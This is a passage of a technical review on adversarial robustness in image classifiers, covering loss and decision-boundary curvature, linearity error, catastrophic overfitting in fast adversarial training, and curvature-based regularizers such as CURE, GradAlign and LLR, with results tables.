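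For the linear classifier, ignoring the small constant, normalized curvature is p‖w‖. Since p is between ½ and 1 for any correctly classified input, C varies by at most a factor of two however confident the classifier is. This may explain a result that Srinivas and colleagues did not explain. In their standard model, gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, but normalized curvature differed by only 2.5%. Networks are usually more confident on training images, which would shrink the gradient and the Hessian together and leave their ratio almost unchanged.

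However, normalized curvature still depends on how steep the scores are. In the table, it rises from 3.7 to 50 because multiplying the scores by ten multiplies ‖w‖ by ten. Dividing by the gradient cancels any rescaling of the loss, but not of the scores inside it. A robust model with lower normalized curvature may therefore have straighter scores, shallower scores, or both.

### How far normalized curvature falls

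Srinivas and colleagues took their measurements on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with a smooth activation function that closely approximates ReLU. Their adversarial training was mild, with three PGD steps at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, and lowered clean accuracy only from 77.42% to 76.96%.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, repeated the measurement at a much larger scale, using a Swin Transformer (an image network that processes a picture in patches) and 3,200 ImageNet images. The robust version was trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 and had 77.20% clean accuracy, compared with 84.19% for the standard version.

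| Average over test or validation images | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, gradient norm | 19.7 | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-100, Hessian norm | 6,062 | 501 |
| CIFAR-100, normalized curvature | 271 | 64 |
| ImageNet, gradient norm | 28.7 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, Hessian norm | about 10⁶ | 0.75 |
| ImageNet, normalized curvature | about 10⁴ | 2.17 |

On CIFAR-100, adversarial training reduced the Hessian norm by a factor of 12 but normalized curvature by only a factor of 4, so much of the drop in the Hessian norm coincided with smaller gradients. On ImageNet, it reduced the Hessian norm by about six orders of magnitude and normalized curvature by more than three. The two experiments differ in dataset, architecture, perturbation norm and strength of training, so they can't show which difference made the reductions on ImageNet so much larger.

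The average for the standard ImageNet model is also unreliable. Its standard deviation is about 10⁵, ten times the average, so a minority of images with enormous values dominate the average. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore also plotted the distribution on a logarithmic scale, and again found a reduction of more than three orders of magnitude. The direction of the change is clear, but the average of about 10⁴ is not a good estimate for a typical image.

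Even 2.17 is not negligible over the region an attacker can use. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 6, which is long enough for the gradient to change substantially. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved images gradually along the path of a PGD attack, both the loss and the size of its gradient rose considerably, even in the robust model.

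They also compared the robust model with a network trained on clean images with a penalty on large gradients. The two had almost the same normalized curvature at the clean images (2.17 and 2.15), but the penalized network's curvature rose much more a short distance along the attack. Measuring curvature only at the clean images would have missed this difference. The penalized network's robust accuracy was 51.58%, compared with 56.16% for the adversarially trained network.

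### The shape of the boundary itself

Boundary curvature avoids the problem of confidence. The boundary is the set of points where the score difference F is zero. At each of these points, the unit normal n = ∇F / ‖∇F‖ is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the side of the correct class. Curvature measures how much this normal tilts over a small step along the boundary, and it is zero where the boundary is flat.

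The shape operator s takes the direction of the step, v, and returns the rate at which the normal tilts, with a minus sign:

s(v) = −(rate of change of n along v)

Carrying out the differentiation gives

s = −P ∇²F P / ‖∇F‖, with P = I − nnᵀ

The matrix P removes a vector's component along the normal and keeps its component along the boundary. The eigenvalues of s are the principal curvatures, and their average is the mean curvature. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the input space, so a CIFAR-10 network has 3,071 principal curvatures at each boundary point. For any direction v along the boundary, vᵀsv is the boundary curvature κ(v) defined earlier.

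Boundary curvature depends only on the shape of the surface. Multiplying the scores by ten multiplies both ∇²F and ∇F by ten, so the ratio does not change. Replacing F with a smooth increasing function of F that is still zero on the boundary adds a term to the Hessian, but that term points along the normal, so P removes it.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already said in 2018 that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter, but their evidence was indirect. It consisted of the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian and plots of the boundary in two-dimensional slices, each containing the normal to the boundary and one random direction. Such a slice omits nearly all the directions in which the boundary could bend.

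### The dispute over earlier formulas

Paiton and colleagues argue that several earlier formulas for boundary curvature were wrong. One formula from 2018 left out the division by ‖∇F‖, so its result depended on the scale of the scores. A later version, in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis, restored the division but used P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, which removes the normal direction only if the gradient has length one. Poole and colleagues had correctly scaled the gradient to length one in 2016, but Paiton and colleagues object that the 2016 formula produces one eigenvalue too many.

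They avoid projection altogether. Near a boundary point, they write one input coordinate as a function g of all the others, so that the boundary becomes the graph of g. The shape operator is then

s = −(I + ∇g∇gᵀ)⁻¹ ∇²g / √(1 + ‖∇g‖²)

For a curve in the plane, this reduces to the textbook formula −g″ / (1 + g′²)^(3/2). At the top of a circle of radius 1, g′ = 0 and g″ = −1, so the formula gives the correct curvature of 1.

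They compared the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature is 1/r. In ten dimensions with r = 1, the average error was 150 for the thesis formula and 0.1 for that of Poole and colleagues. Their own formula was correct to about 16 decimal places.

Paiton and colleagues' criticism of the thesis formula looks justified, but their criticism of Poole and colleagues' formula is overstated. In n dimensions, Poole and colleagues' formula gives n eigenvalues, while a sphere of radius r has n − 1 principal curvatures. If the extra eigenvalue is zero and the others are exactly right, the average error should be 1/(nr), and all nine errors that Paiton and colleagues report for this formula match that value. The extra zero belongs to the normal direction and is easy to discard. Keeping it would change the mean curvature of a CIFAR-10 boundary by only 1 part in 3,072. For directions along the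 boundary, the formula is also identical to an intermediate step in Paiton and colleagues' own derivation.

### A flatter boundary

Paiton and colleagues applied their method to standard and robust ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. They used 50 test images, five from each class, and the boundary points in the first ten perpendicular directions found for each image. They chose ELU activations as smooth units and report that this hardly affected clean or robust accuracy.

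The robust network's boundary was flatter, with principal curvatures closer to zero. This was true at boundary points near an image and at those between two correctly classified test images, which are usually much farther away, but the change was larger near the images. At every point measured, the boundary was shaped like a saddle, bending towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training reduced both kinds of bending.

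Curvature has units of 1/length and the robust boundary is farther from the images, so a fall in absolute curvature doesn't prove that the boundary is flatter relative to its distance. If adversarial training only enlarged the region around each image by a factor of 7.5 (the estimated ratio of the median distances), every curvature would fall by a factor of 7.5 with no change in shape. Paiton and colleagues plot the curvatures without relating them to distance, but they also measured the ratio of the largest distance within a subspace to the largest distance along its axes. This ratio would stay the same if the region only grew. It was lower in the robust network, which suggests that the shape changed too.

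### Random directions and negative curvature

The curvature of the boundary also depends on the directions in which it is measured. Paiton and colleagues restricted the shape operator s to different subspaces by computing QsQᵀ, where the rows of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. They used subspaces spanned by the nearest-boundary directions and random subspaces. Curvature was much larger in the nearest-boundary subspaces, and the difference between the standard and robust networks was also clearer there.

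This is expected if only a few principal curvatures are large. A random direction along the boundary is a mixture of all 3,071 principal directions, so its curvature is usually close to the average principal curvature, and the few large values have little effect on it. Comparing the two networks using random slices would therefore underestimate the effect of adversarial training.

In the standard network, the boundary's mean curvature near the images tended to be negative. In Paiton and colleagues' convention, this means that the boundary bends away from the image on average, like the surface of a ball that sits next to the image and contains the wrong class. From such a boundary point, a small sideways step in a random direction tends to lead back into the correct class.

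Part of this negative tendency could come from the way the points were chosen. If a boundary wraps around an image like a sphere, the nearest point can't have a radius of curvature smaller than its distance from the image, or another point would be nearer. At a distance of 0.11, roughly the median for the standard network, this limits positive curvature to about 1/0.11 ≈ 9. Negative curvature has no such limit, so the nearest points tend to be where the wrong class bulges towards the image. This effect can't explain why the standard network's curvature was more negative, because the limit is stricter for the robust network, whose boundary is farther away.

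These samples are small. Paiton and colleagues trained one network of each kind on CIFAR-10, and they checked a larger architecture, a WideResNet-70, on only ten images with eight directions each. Its curvatures were largely the same as the ResNet-50's. They also trained MNIST networks from five random starting points and used only one CIFAR-10 network of each kind because the MNIST networks varied little. The MNIST results followed the same general pattern, with lower curvature overall than on CIFAR-10. Within the nearest-boundary subspaces, however, the robust MNIST network's boundary was more curved than the robust CIFAR-10 network's.

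### Curvature along a sequence of images

Some researchers use "curvature" for a property of the path that a video traces through a network. Each frame produces a list of activations at a given layer, which is a point xₜ in a high-dimensional space, and successive frames form a path. Let vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁ be the step from one frame to the next. The curvature at time t is the angle between successive steps,

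cₜ = arccos( vₜ·vₜ₊₁ / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖) )

and its average over the video describes the whole path. An average of 0° means a perfectly straight path, and 90° means a right-angled turn at every frame. Earlier experiments had suggested that people's perception of natural videos follows a straighter path than the pixels do, which may make it easier to predict what comes next.

The curvature of a video's path through a network need not be related to the curvature of the loss or of the boundary. A network made only of linear layers has a flat boundary between any two classes, but a video's path through it can still bend, because the path is usually already curved in pixel space. Successive frames also tend to differ from each other by far more than an adversarial perturbation changes an image.

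However, path curvature does fall after adversarial training. *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (Harrington, DuTell et al., 2023) compared many pretrained networks on natural videos. Every adversarially trained recognition network had a straighter path at its output layer than its standard counterpart, and most had a straighter path than the pixels. The standard recognition networks had the most curved paths at the output. For ResNet-50 networks trained with ℓ∞ attacks, a larger training radius gave a straighter path. ResNet-50 networks trained with ℓ2 attacks had the straightest paths of all, but the radius made little difference.

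Among robust ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, straighter paths were associated with higher robust accuracy. But networks designed to withstand blur, noise and other corruptions did not straighten the videos' paths. Neither did a network with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex, although earlier work had found it more resistant to attack than a normal network. Harrington and colleagues conclude that robustness alone does not straighten the path, but adversarial training does.

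The effect also depended on the task. Harrington and colleagues tested 12 segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, and found that adversarial training reduced path curvature only slightly. In all 12, paths were more curved at the output than in pixel space. They argue that a segmentation network has to follow every movement in the video, so a straight path would not help, whereas a recognition network should give the same answer as long as the object stays in view.

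They tested this idea of stability on VGGSound, a large video dataset, with one standard and one robust ResNet-50. The robust network's probability for the correct label varied less from frame to frame than the standard network's. Lower confidence may partly explain this, since a probability that stays low has less room to vary.

Clean accuracy did not increase as paths became straighter. Harrington and colleagues note that training against stronger attacks does not often improve test accuracy, and they cite earlier work that found the same.

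## How close to linear does the loss become, and when does training fail to make it so?

The success of a gradient attack depends on how closely the gradient at an image predicts the loss across the whole allowed region. The linearity error γ is the largest difference between the predicted and actual loss in that region.

### Searching for the worst violation

Finding γ, like finding an adversarial example, requires a search. Qin and colleagues ran 50 steps of PGD with the Adam optimizer to maximise the gap between the true loss and its linear approximation, rather than the loss itself. The search may miss the worst δ, so the measured value is a lower bound on γ.

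The earlier example max(0, x − 0.3) shows how the linearity error γ differs from curvature at a point. At x = 0 the function has zero curvature, and its straight-line prediction is zero everywhere. Within a radius of 0.2 this prediction is exact, so γ = 0. Within a radius of 1 the function reaches 0.7, so γ = 0.7. γ is above zero if the function bends anywhere inside the radius, including at the kinks of a ReLU network.

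γ is in units of the loss, −log p_y, so it can be converted into a ratio of probabilities. If γ is 0.1, the network's probability for the correct class differs from the linear approximation's prediction by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. If γ is 10, the factor can be about 22,000.

### Training with too few steps

In 2019, Qin and colleagues trained five copies of a wide 28-layer network (WideResNet-28-10) on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, varying the number of PGD steps in the training attack. The robust accuracies below are for a strong attack that targets every wrong class in turn.

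| PGD steps in training | γ, order of magnitude | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

Increasing the number of steps from two to four reduced γ by about two orders of magnitude and raised robust accuracy from zero to 46%. Increasing it from four to sixteen added only 0.23 percentage points. The failure is hard to detect from clean accuracy, because the two networks that failed scored only a few points below the others.

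γ also grows with the network's confidence, so a γ of 10 doesn't prove that the loss is jagged. For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and F = 1, γ at a radius of 0.4 is 0.46. Multiplying the scores by ten raises γ to 10, although FGSM would find the worst perturbation in both cases. But confidence can't fully explain the γ of the networks trained with one or two steps, because Qin and colleagues also plotted their loss around a test image of a deer, and the surface was jagged.

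### Why weak attacks become almost as good as strong ones

The definition of γ limits how much a stronger attack can gain over FGSM. Let g be the input gradient. The FGSM perturbation ε · sign(g) makes the linear term δᵀg as large as possible, at ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. The true loss at that point is at least

ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − γ

and nowhere in the allowed region does it exceed

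ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ

So no attack can raise the loss more than 2γ above the loss FGSM reaches. With γ = 0.1, the possible gain is 0.2, which matters only for images that are already close to being misclassified. With γ = 10, the possible gain is 20, which makes the bound almost useless.

The 2018 fine-tuning experiment of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 4/255, shows the effect on accuracy.

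| Attack | Standard model | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool, ℓ∞ version | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call it somewhat paradoxical that a simple attack fools the fine-tuned network almost as often as an elaborate one, even though the network is harder to fool.

Adversarial training does not fully close the gap. In another of Qin and colleagues' networks, trained adversarially at 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 54.43% to 48.79% as they strengthened the attack. They suggest that some gradient masking may remain even after ordinary adversarial training. But part of the drop may have occurred because the stronger attack also tried more target classes.

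### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training is attractive because FGSM needs one gradient per image, while PGD may need ten. It often works for a while and then fails within a single epoch, a failure that Wong, Rice and Kolter named catastrophic overfitting in 2020.

Early in training the loss is close to linear, so the point FGSM reaches has nearly the highest loss in the region. Training lowers the loss only at that point, which is enough to make the network somewhat robust while the loss stays close to linear. But the network can also lower the loss there by curving the loss surface. Suppose that, along the FGSM direction, the loss is 0.5 at the image, 3 halfway to the edge of the region and 0.1 at the edge. FGSM steps straight to the edge, where the loss is 0.1, so the weight update doesn't lower the peak. The gradient at the image no longer predicts where the loss is high, so later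 FGSM steps also miss those points, which PGD finds by taking smaller steps.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked this with a measure they call gradient alignment:

E[ cos( ∇ₓℓ(x), ∇ₓℓ(x + η) ) ]

The noise η changes each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε, and E averages over images and noise. Alignment is 1 if the gradient keeps its direction throughout the region and about 0 if gradients at nearby points are perpendicular. Unlike γ, it doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so alignment is 1 for the linear classifier above at any level of confidence.

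When a ResNet-18 was trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM until about epoch 23. Then, within an epoch, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, which corresponds to angles of about 18° and 87°. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, but accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so monitoring training with FGSM alone would have shown a large improvement.

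*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) found the same pattern in the linearity error at the FGSM point. The error jumped when robust accuracy collapsed, but stayed very small in a network trained with a multi-step attack. The collapsed network had 78.4% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. This is gradient masking caused by a loss of linearity, and a short multi-step attack can also miss it. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), accuracy under three small PGD steps rose to 86% during a collapse that ten steps revealed.

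### A collapse caused by one filter

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect. It had one convolutional layer with four filters, each computing a weighted sum over every 3 × 3 patch of the image, followed by ReLU units. They trained the network with FGSM at 10/255, and it collapsed around epoch 6.

One of the four filters had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. Its weights then grew much larger than those of the others. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

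With the Laplace filter, slight random noise changes which ReLU units are on, and this destroys the alignment between the input gradients for the clean and noisy images. A patch contributes to the gradient only if its unit is on, which requires the filter's output there to be positive. On a clean image, the output was mostly negative, so few units were on. The noise switched on nearly half of the units. If all patches have equal weight, the cosine between the two gradients is the number of units on in both images, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers on in each. With 4 units on for the clean image and 50 for the noisy one, at most 4 can be on in both, so the cosine is at most 4 / √(4 × 50) ≈ 0.28.

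In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse. Pan later tried something similar on a collapsed ResNet-18, giving the groups of weights that had changed most their pre-collapse values. This raised robust accuracy on held-out images from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse, so the damage was spread widely across the network.

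### Why a random start helps

Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed starting FGSM from a random point in the allowed region, and they thought this prevented the collapse by making the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by removing variety from PGD training, moving every perturbation to a corner of the region, where each pixel value changes by exactly ε. Robust accuracy did not fall: it was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training.

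Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. If FGSM starts at a random point, moves each pixel value by α and then projects back into the region, the mean squared change per pixel value is

−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3

With a random start and the recommended step size α = 1.25ε, the mean squared change per pixel value is 0.79ε². This is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 0.89ε, or 7/255 when ε is 8/255. The second-order part of the linearity error grows with the square of the perturbation's length, so it is about a fifth smaller than with a full step of ε. If this reduction is why the random start helps, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do equally well. It reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step. Training was stopped before any collapse in all three cases.

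On CIFAR-10, a random start raised the largest radius at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was still zero at 10/255. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at any tested radius up to 6/255, while training with a random start collapsed at 6/255. Each ImageNet setting was run only once, so this reversal may be due to chance.

### Does keeping the loss linear prevent the collapse?

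The most direct evidence comes from GradAlign, a method in which Andriushchenko and Flammarion keep gradient alignment high by adding a penalty on 1 minus the alignment to the training loss. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, averaged over five training runs without early stopping.

| Training method | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
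| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both radii but made no improvement where training did not collapse without it. Penalising the gradient's length worked at 8/255 but was unreliable at 16/255, with an average of 13.64% and a standard deviation of 11.2 points. This suggests that keeping the gradient's direction stable matters more than keeping its length small.

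The table also shows that two PGD steps were enough at 8/255, contrary to Qin and colleagues' result, when the learning-rate schedule, optimizer and step size were different. Two steps were too few at 16/255, where the standard deviation of 14 points indicates that some runs collapsed and others did not. The number of steps needed to keep the loss nearly linear therefore depends on the radius and the training setup.

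Sivashankar and Selvam (2022), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, argue that high linearity may be sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but is not necessary. They trained a small five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 16/255. Robust accuracy kept rising after gradient alignment had dropped considerably. It later fell, then recovered while alignment was still almost zero. When they added GradAlign, alignment stayed high and robust accuracy did not fall.

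Sivashankar and Selvam's evidence that robustness doesn't require gradient alignment is weak because they measured robustness with ten-step PGD on only 1,000 test images. PGD is least reliable when gradients at neighbouring points are nearly perpendicular, so gradient masking may explain some of the robustness they measured. PGD can overstate robustness by a wide margin. In Pan's experiments, two networks that had collapsed under a different one-step training method kept about 25% accuracy against 50-step PGD but less than 8% against AutoAttack, a standard suite of stronger attacks. The small network's behaviour may also not carry over to larger ones, and Sivashankar and Selvam note that alignment and robustness fell together in the ResNet-18.

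One of Pan's runs seems to cast doubt on sufficiency too, though it doesn't show how linear the loss was around the test images that the network got wrong. The network collapsed on the test set while the cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction stayed at 0.854. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this cosine closely tracks gradient alignment, but Pan measured it on validation images, where the network still had 59.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD.

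### What sets off the loss of linearity?

The loss starts to become less linear before robust accuracy collapses. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before a collapse, a few FGSM perturbations already lower the loss they are supposed to raise, which is impossible if the loss is linear. Pan evaluated a ResNet-18 every 50 batches and found that the cosine between the two attack directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Measurements taken once per epoch miss this decline.

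Pan attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights that barely affects the training loss. To test this, he evaluated networks at points on the line between the current weights and their running average, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Along this line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69 to 77% of its starting value. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back to the robust ones. Images with the smallest score margins tended to lose their robustness first.

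This is a better explanation of why the network does not recover than of why the drift begins. Pan's theory assumes that the weights drift in no consistent direction, but he acknowledges that the drift has a persistent bias in plain FGSM training, where he took these measurements. Resetting the weights to their average did not reliably fix plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifted too.

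A shortcut in the training data could cause such a bias. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to link a small trigger pattern to a class. They argue that FGSM perturbations contain a faint pattern specific to the correct class, and that the network learns to classify by this pattern instead of by the image. This would explain why, after a collapse, accuracy can be higher on perturbed training images than on clean ones.

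They tested the idea by adding a term to the training loss that pushes each perturbation away from the average pattern for its class. In FGSM training with a random start at 16/255, final accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 0.00% to 33.99%, and clean accuracy fell from 80.80% to 73.34%. Accuracy under AutoAttack was only 14.76%, so ten-step PGD overstated the gain.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes instead that the network forgets features shared by several classes. The paper's measure of how much the network uses these features dropped sharply after the collapse. However, the paper compares networks only at epoch 10, at the best checkpoint and after the collapse, so the forgetting could be either a cause or a result of the collapse.

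## Is the flatter loss a cause of robustness or a side effect?

GradAlign prevents one-step adversarial training from collapsing by keeping the gradient's direction stable, but the network still trains on adversarial examples, so its robustness could come from those examples. Adversarial training moves the boundary, shrinks the gradient and lowers the curvature at once, so comparing a standard network with a robust one can't show which change causes the others.

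In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved the bound given earlier, which links curvature to boundary distance. They then trained networks to have a flat loss, without showing them any adversarial examples, to see whether the networks would become robust. In 2022, Srinivas and colleagues took a similar approach with networks designed to have low curvature.

### What the curvature bound guarantees

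The bound applies to a network with two classes. As before, g is the input gradient, H is the input Hessian, and ν is H's largest eigenvalue, which the theorem assumes is not negative. The predicted class flips when the loss reaches a threshold t, which is log 2 for cross-entropy. The loss gap c = t − ℓ(x) is the amount by which the loss has to rise. If the loss is exactly quadratic, a perturbation r flips the class only if

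gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr ≥ c

Let α be the length of r. The first term is at most ‖g‖α, which it reaches when r points along the gradient. The second is at most ½να², which it reaches when r points along the direction of greatest curvature. So any perturbation that flips the class must satisfy

‖g‖α + ½να² ≥ c

The left side grows with α, so the shortest possible perturbation makes the two sides equal. Solving the quadratic equation for α gives the lower bound

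α ≥ (‖g‖ / ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc / ‖g‖²) − 1 )

The table gives this guaranteed distance for a loss gap of 1.

| Gradient norm | ν = 0 | ν = 2 | ν = 10 | ν = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.073 |

The effect of curvature on the guaranteed distance depends on the gradient. With a gradient norm of 1, raising the curvature from 0 to 100 cuts the distance from 1 to 0.13. With a gradient norm of 10, the slope alone carries the loss over the threshold within a distance of 0.1, and reducing the curvature from 100 to 0 increases the guaranteed distance by only about a third. The benefit of shrinking the gradient likewise depends on the curvature. Cutting the gradient norm from 1 to 0.1 makes the distance ten times longer at zero curvature, but only about 7% longer at a curvature of 100.

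The quadratic assumption leaves out any change in curvature between the image and the boundary. H describes the loss at x, and a loss that is flat there may bend sharply a short distance away. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, removed the assumption. They work with the score difference F instead of the loss, and show that any ℓ2 perturbation that flips the class has a length of at least

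max over R > 0 of min{ R, F(x) / (‖∇F(x)‖ + ½R·K_R) }

where K_R is the largest Hessian norm anywhere within distance R of the image. If the Hessian norm is the same everywhere, this leads to the same quadratic equation as before. With F = 1, a gradient norm of 1 and K_R = 2, the guaranteed distance is again 0.62. The price of the more general result is that K_R requires a search over the whole region, which is too expensive during training. When Mustafa and colleagues turned their bound into a training penalty, they went back to the Hessian at the training image alone.

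Neither theorem shows what happens in real training, because both compare networks that differ only in curvature. A training method that lowers ν will usually change g and c too.

### Penalising curvature directly

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their penalty CURE, for curvature regularization. Ideally it would penalise the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z. Estimating that average well takes many directions, and each one needs another backward pass. But only a few eigenvalues are large, and the gradient tends to lie close to the direction of greatest curvature, so CURE uses one direction per image:

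1. Compute the input gradient at the clean image.
2. Take the sign of each entry and scale the result to length one. Call this direction z.
3. Compute the input gradient again at x + hz.
4. Square the length of the difference between the two gradients. This is the penalty.
5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the clean image plus a multiple of the penalty.

They applied this penalty to pretrained networks for 20 epochs, raising h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. The penalty only discourages changes in the gradient, and the network is never trained to give a perturbed image its correct label.

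The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 under 20 steps of PGD. The adversarial training figures come from Mądry and colleagues. Before CURE, both networks had just under 95% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
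| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

On SVHN, a ResNet-18 trained with CURE reached 28.4% robust accuracy at a radius of 12/255, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training and 0.9% for standard training.

A penalty on changes in the gradient could in principle produce gradient masking, so CURE needs to be tested with strong attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps on the wide network, which lowered its robust accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients was less successful than PGD. In 2019, Qin and colleagues ran a stronger attack on a published wide CURE network, with 200 steps towards every wrong class from 20 random starts, and found 37.57% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' published network kept 44.54% under the same attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*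 (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, reports 38.50% for the wide CURE network, 33.70% for the ResNet-18 and 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. CURE therefore does make networks robust, but less robust than Mądry and colleagues' network.

Part of the gap came from the training recipe. When Qin and colleagues retrained models with both methods, using a better learning-rate schedule and smooth activations, CURE reached 45.43% accuracy under their strongest attack and adversarial training reached 48.79%. The gap was about twice as large under a weaker attack (47.28% against 53.96%). Switching to the stronger attack lowered accuracy more for adversarial training than for CURE.

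Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that lower curvature drives robustness in adversarial training and is not just a by-product. They showed that their CURE network had a curvature profile close to that of a network fine-tuned on adversarial examples, and that curvature fell during CURE training as robust accuracy rose. They suggested that the remaining gap might come from higher-order effects that a Hessian doesn't capture, or from poor choices of h and the penalty's weight. Qin and colleagues' retraining partly supports the second explanation, but it didn't close the gap.

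### Penalising the linearity error

Qin and colleagues' penalty covers the whole region an attacker can use. It comes from the inequality given earlier, which limits the change in the loss to the size of the linear prediction δᵀ∇ₓℓ(x) plus γ. The inequality holds because the true change is the linear prediction plus its error, and γ is the largest error within the radius. Their local linearity regularizer (LLR) penalises both terms by minimising

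ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ | δ*ᵀ∇ₓℓ(x) |

where δ* is the perturbation at which the straight-line prediction is worst, and λ and μ are fixed weights. For each batch, the algorithm starts from a random perturbation, takes a few gradient steps to increase the prediction error, and then updates the weights to reduce the clean loss and both penalties.

The robust accuracies below are against Qin and colleagues' strongest attack on CIFAR-10 and against a less thorough attack on the first 1,000 ImageNet test images. The CIFAR-10 networks are WideResNet-28-8 and the ImageNet networks are ResNet-152.

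| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 85.11% | 48.79% |
| | LLR, γ only | 84.75% | 49.38% |
| | LLR, both terms | 86.83% | 51.13% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial | 69.20% | 39.70% |
| | LLR, γ only | 71.40% | 41.30% |
| | LLR, both terms | 72.70% | 47.00% |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | Adversarial | 64.10% | 6.30% |
| | LLR, both terms | 51.20% | 6.10% |

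At the two smaller radii, LLR matched or beat adversarial training on both clean and robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, its search took two steps instead of 30, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. A larger CIFAR-10 network trained with LLR reached 52.81% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack later confirmed this result, measuring 52.84%. At 16/255, LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower than adversarial training's, and its robust accuracy was no better. Qin and colleagues suspect that this radius is too large for a sensible test because their perturbations could erase objects from the picture.

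The ImageNet result dates from 2019, and adversarial training has improved since. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reached about 56% accuracy at 4/255 with an adversarially trained Swin Transformer, though that architecture differs from the one in the 2019 result and they tested it with AutoAttack.

LLR is a less clean test of flatness than CURE because its objective is close to that of adversarial training. Adversarial training tries to minimise the worst loss within the radius, and by the inequality, that loss is at most the clean loss plus the largest possible gradient term plus γ. Lowering this upper limit should produce robustness whether or not flatness matters in its own right. LLR does show that a network can become robust without any training step on the loss at a worst-case image.

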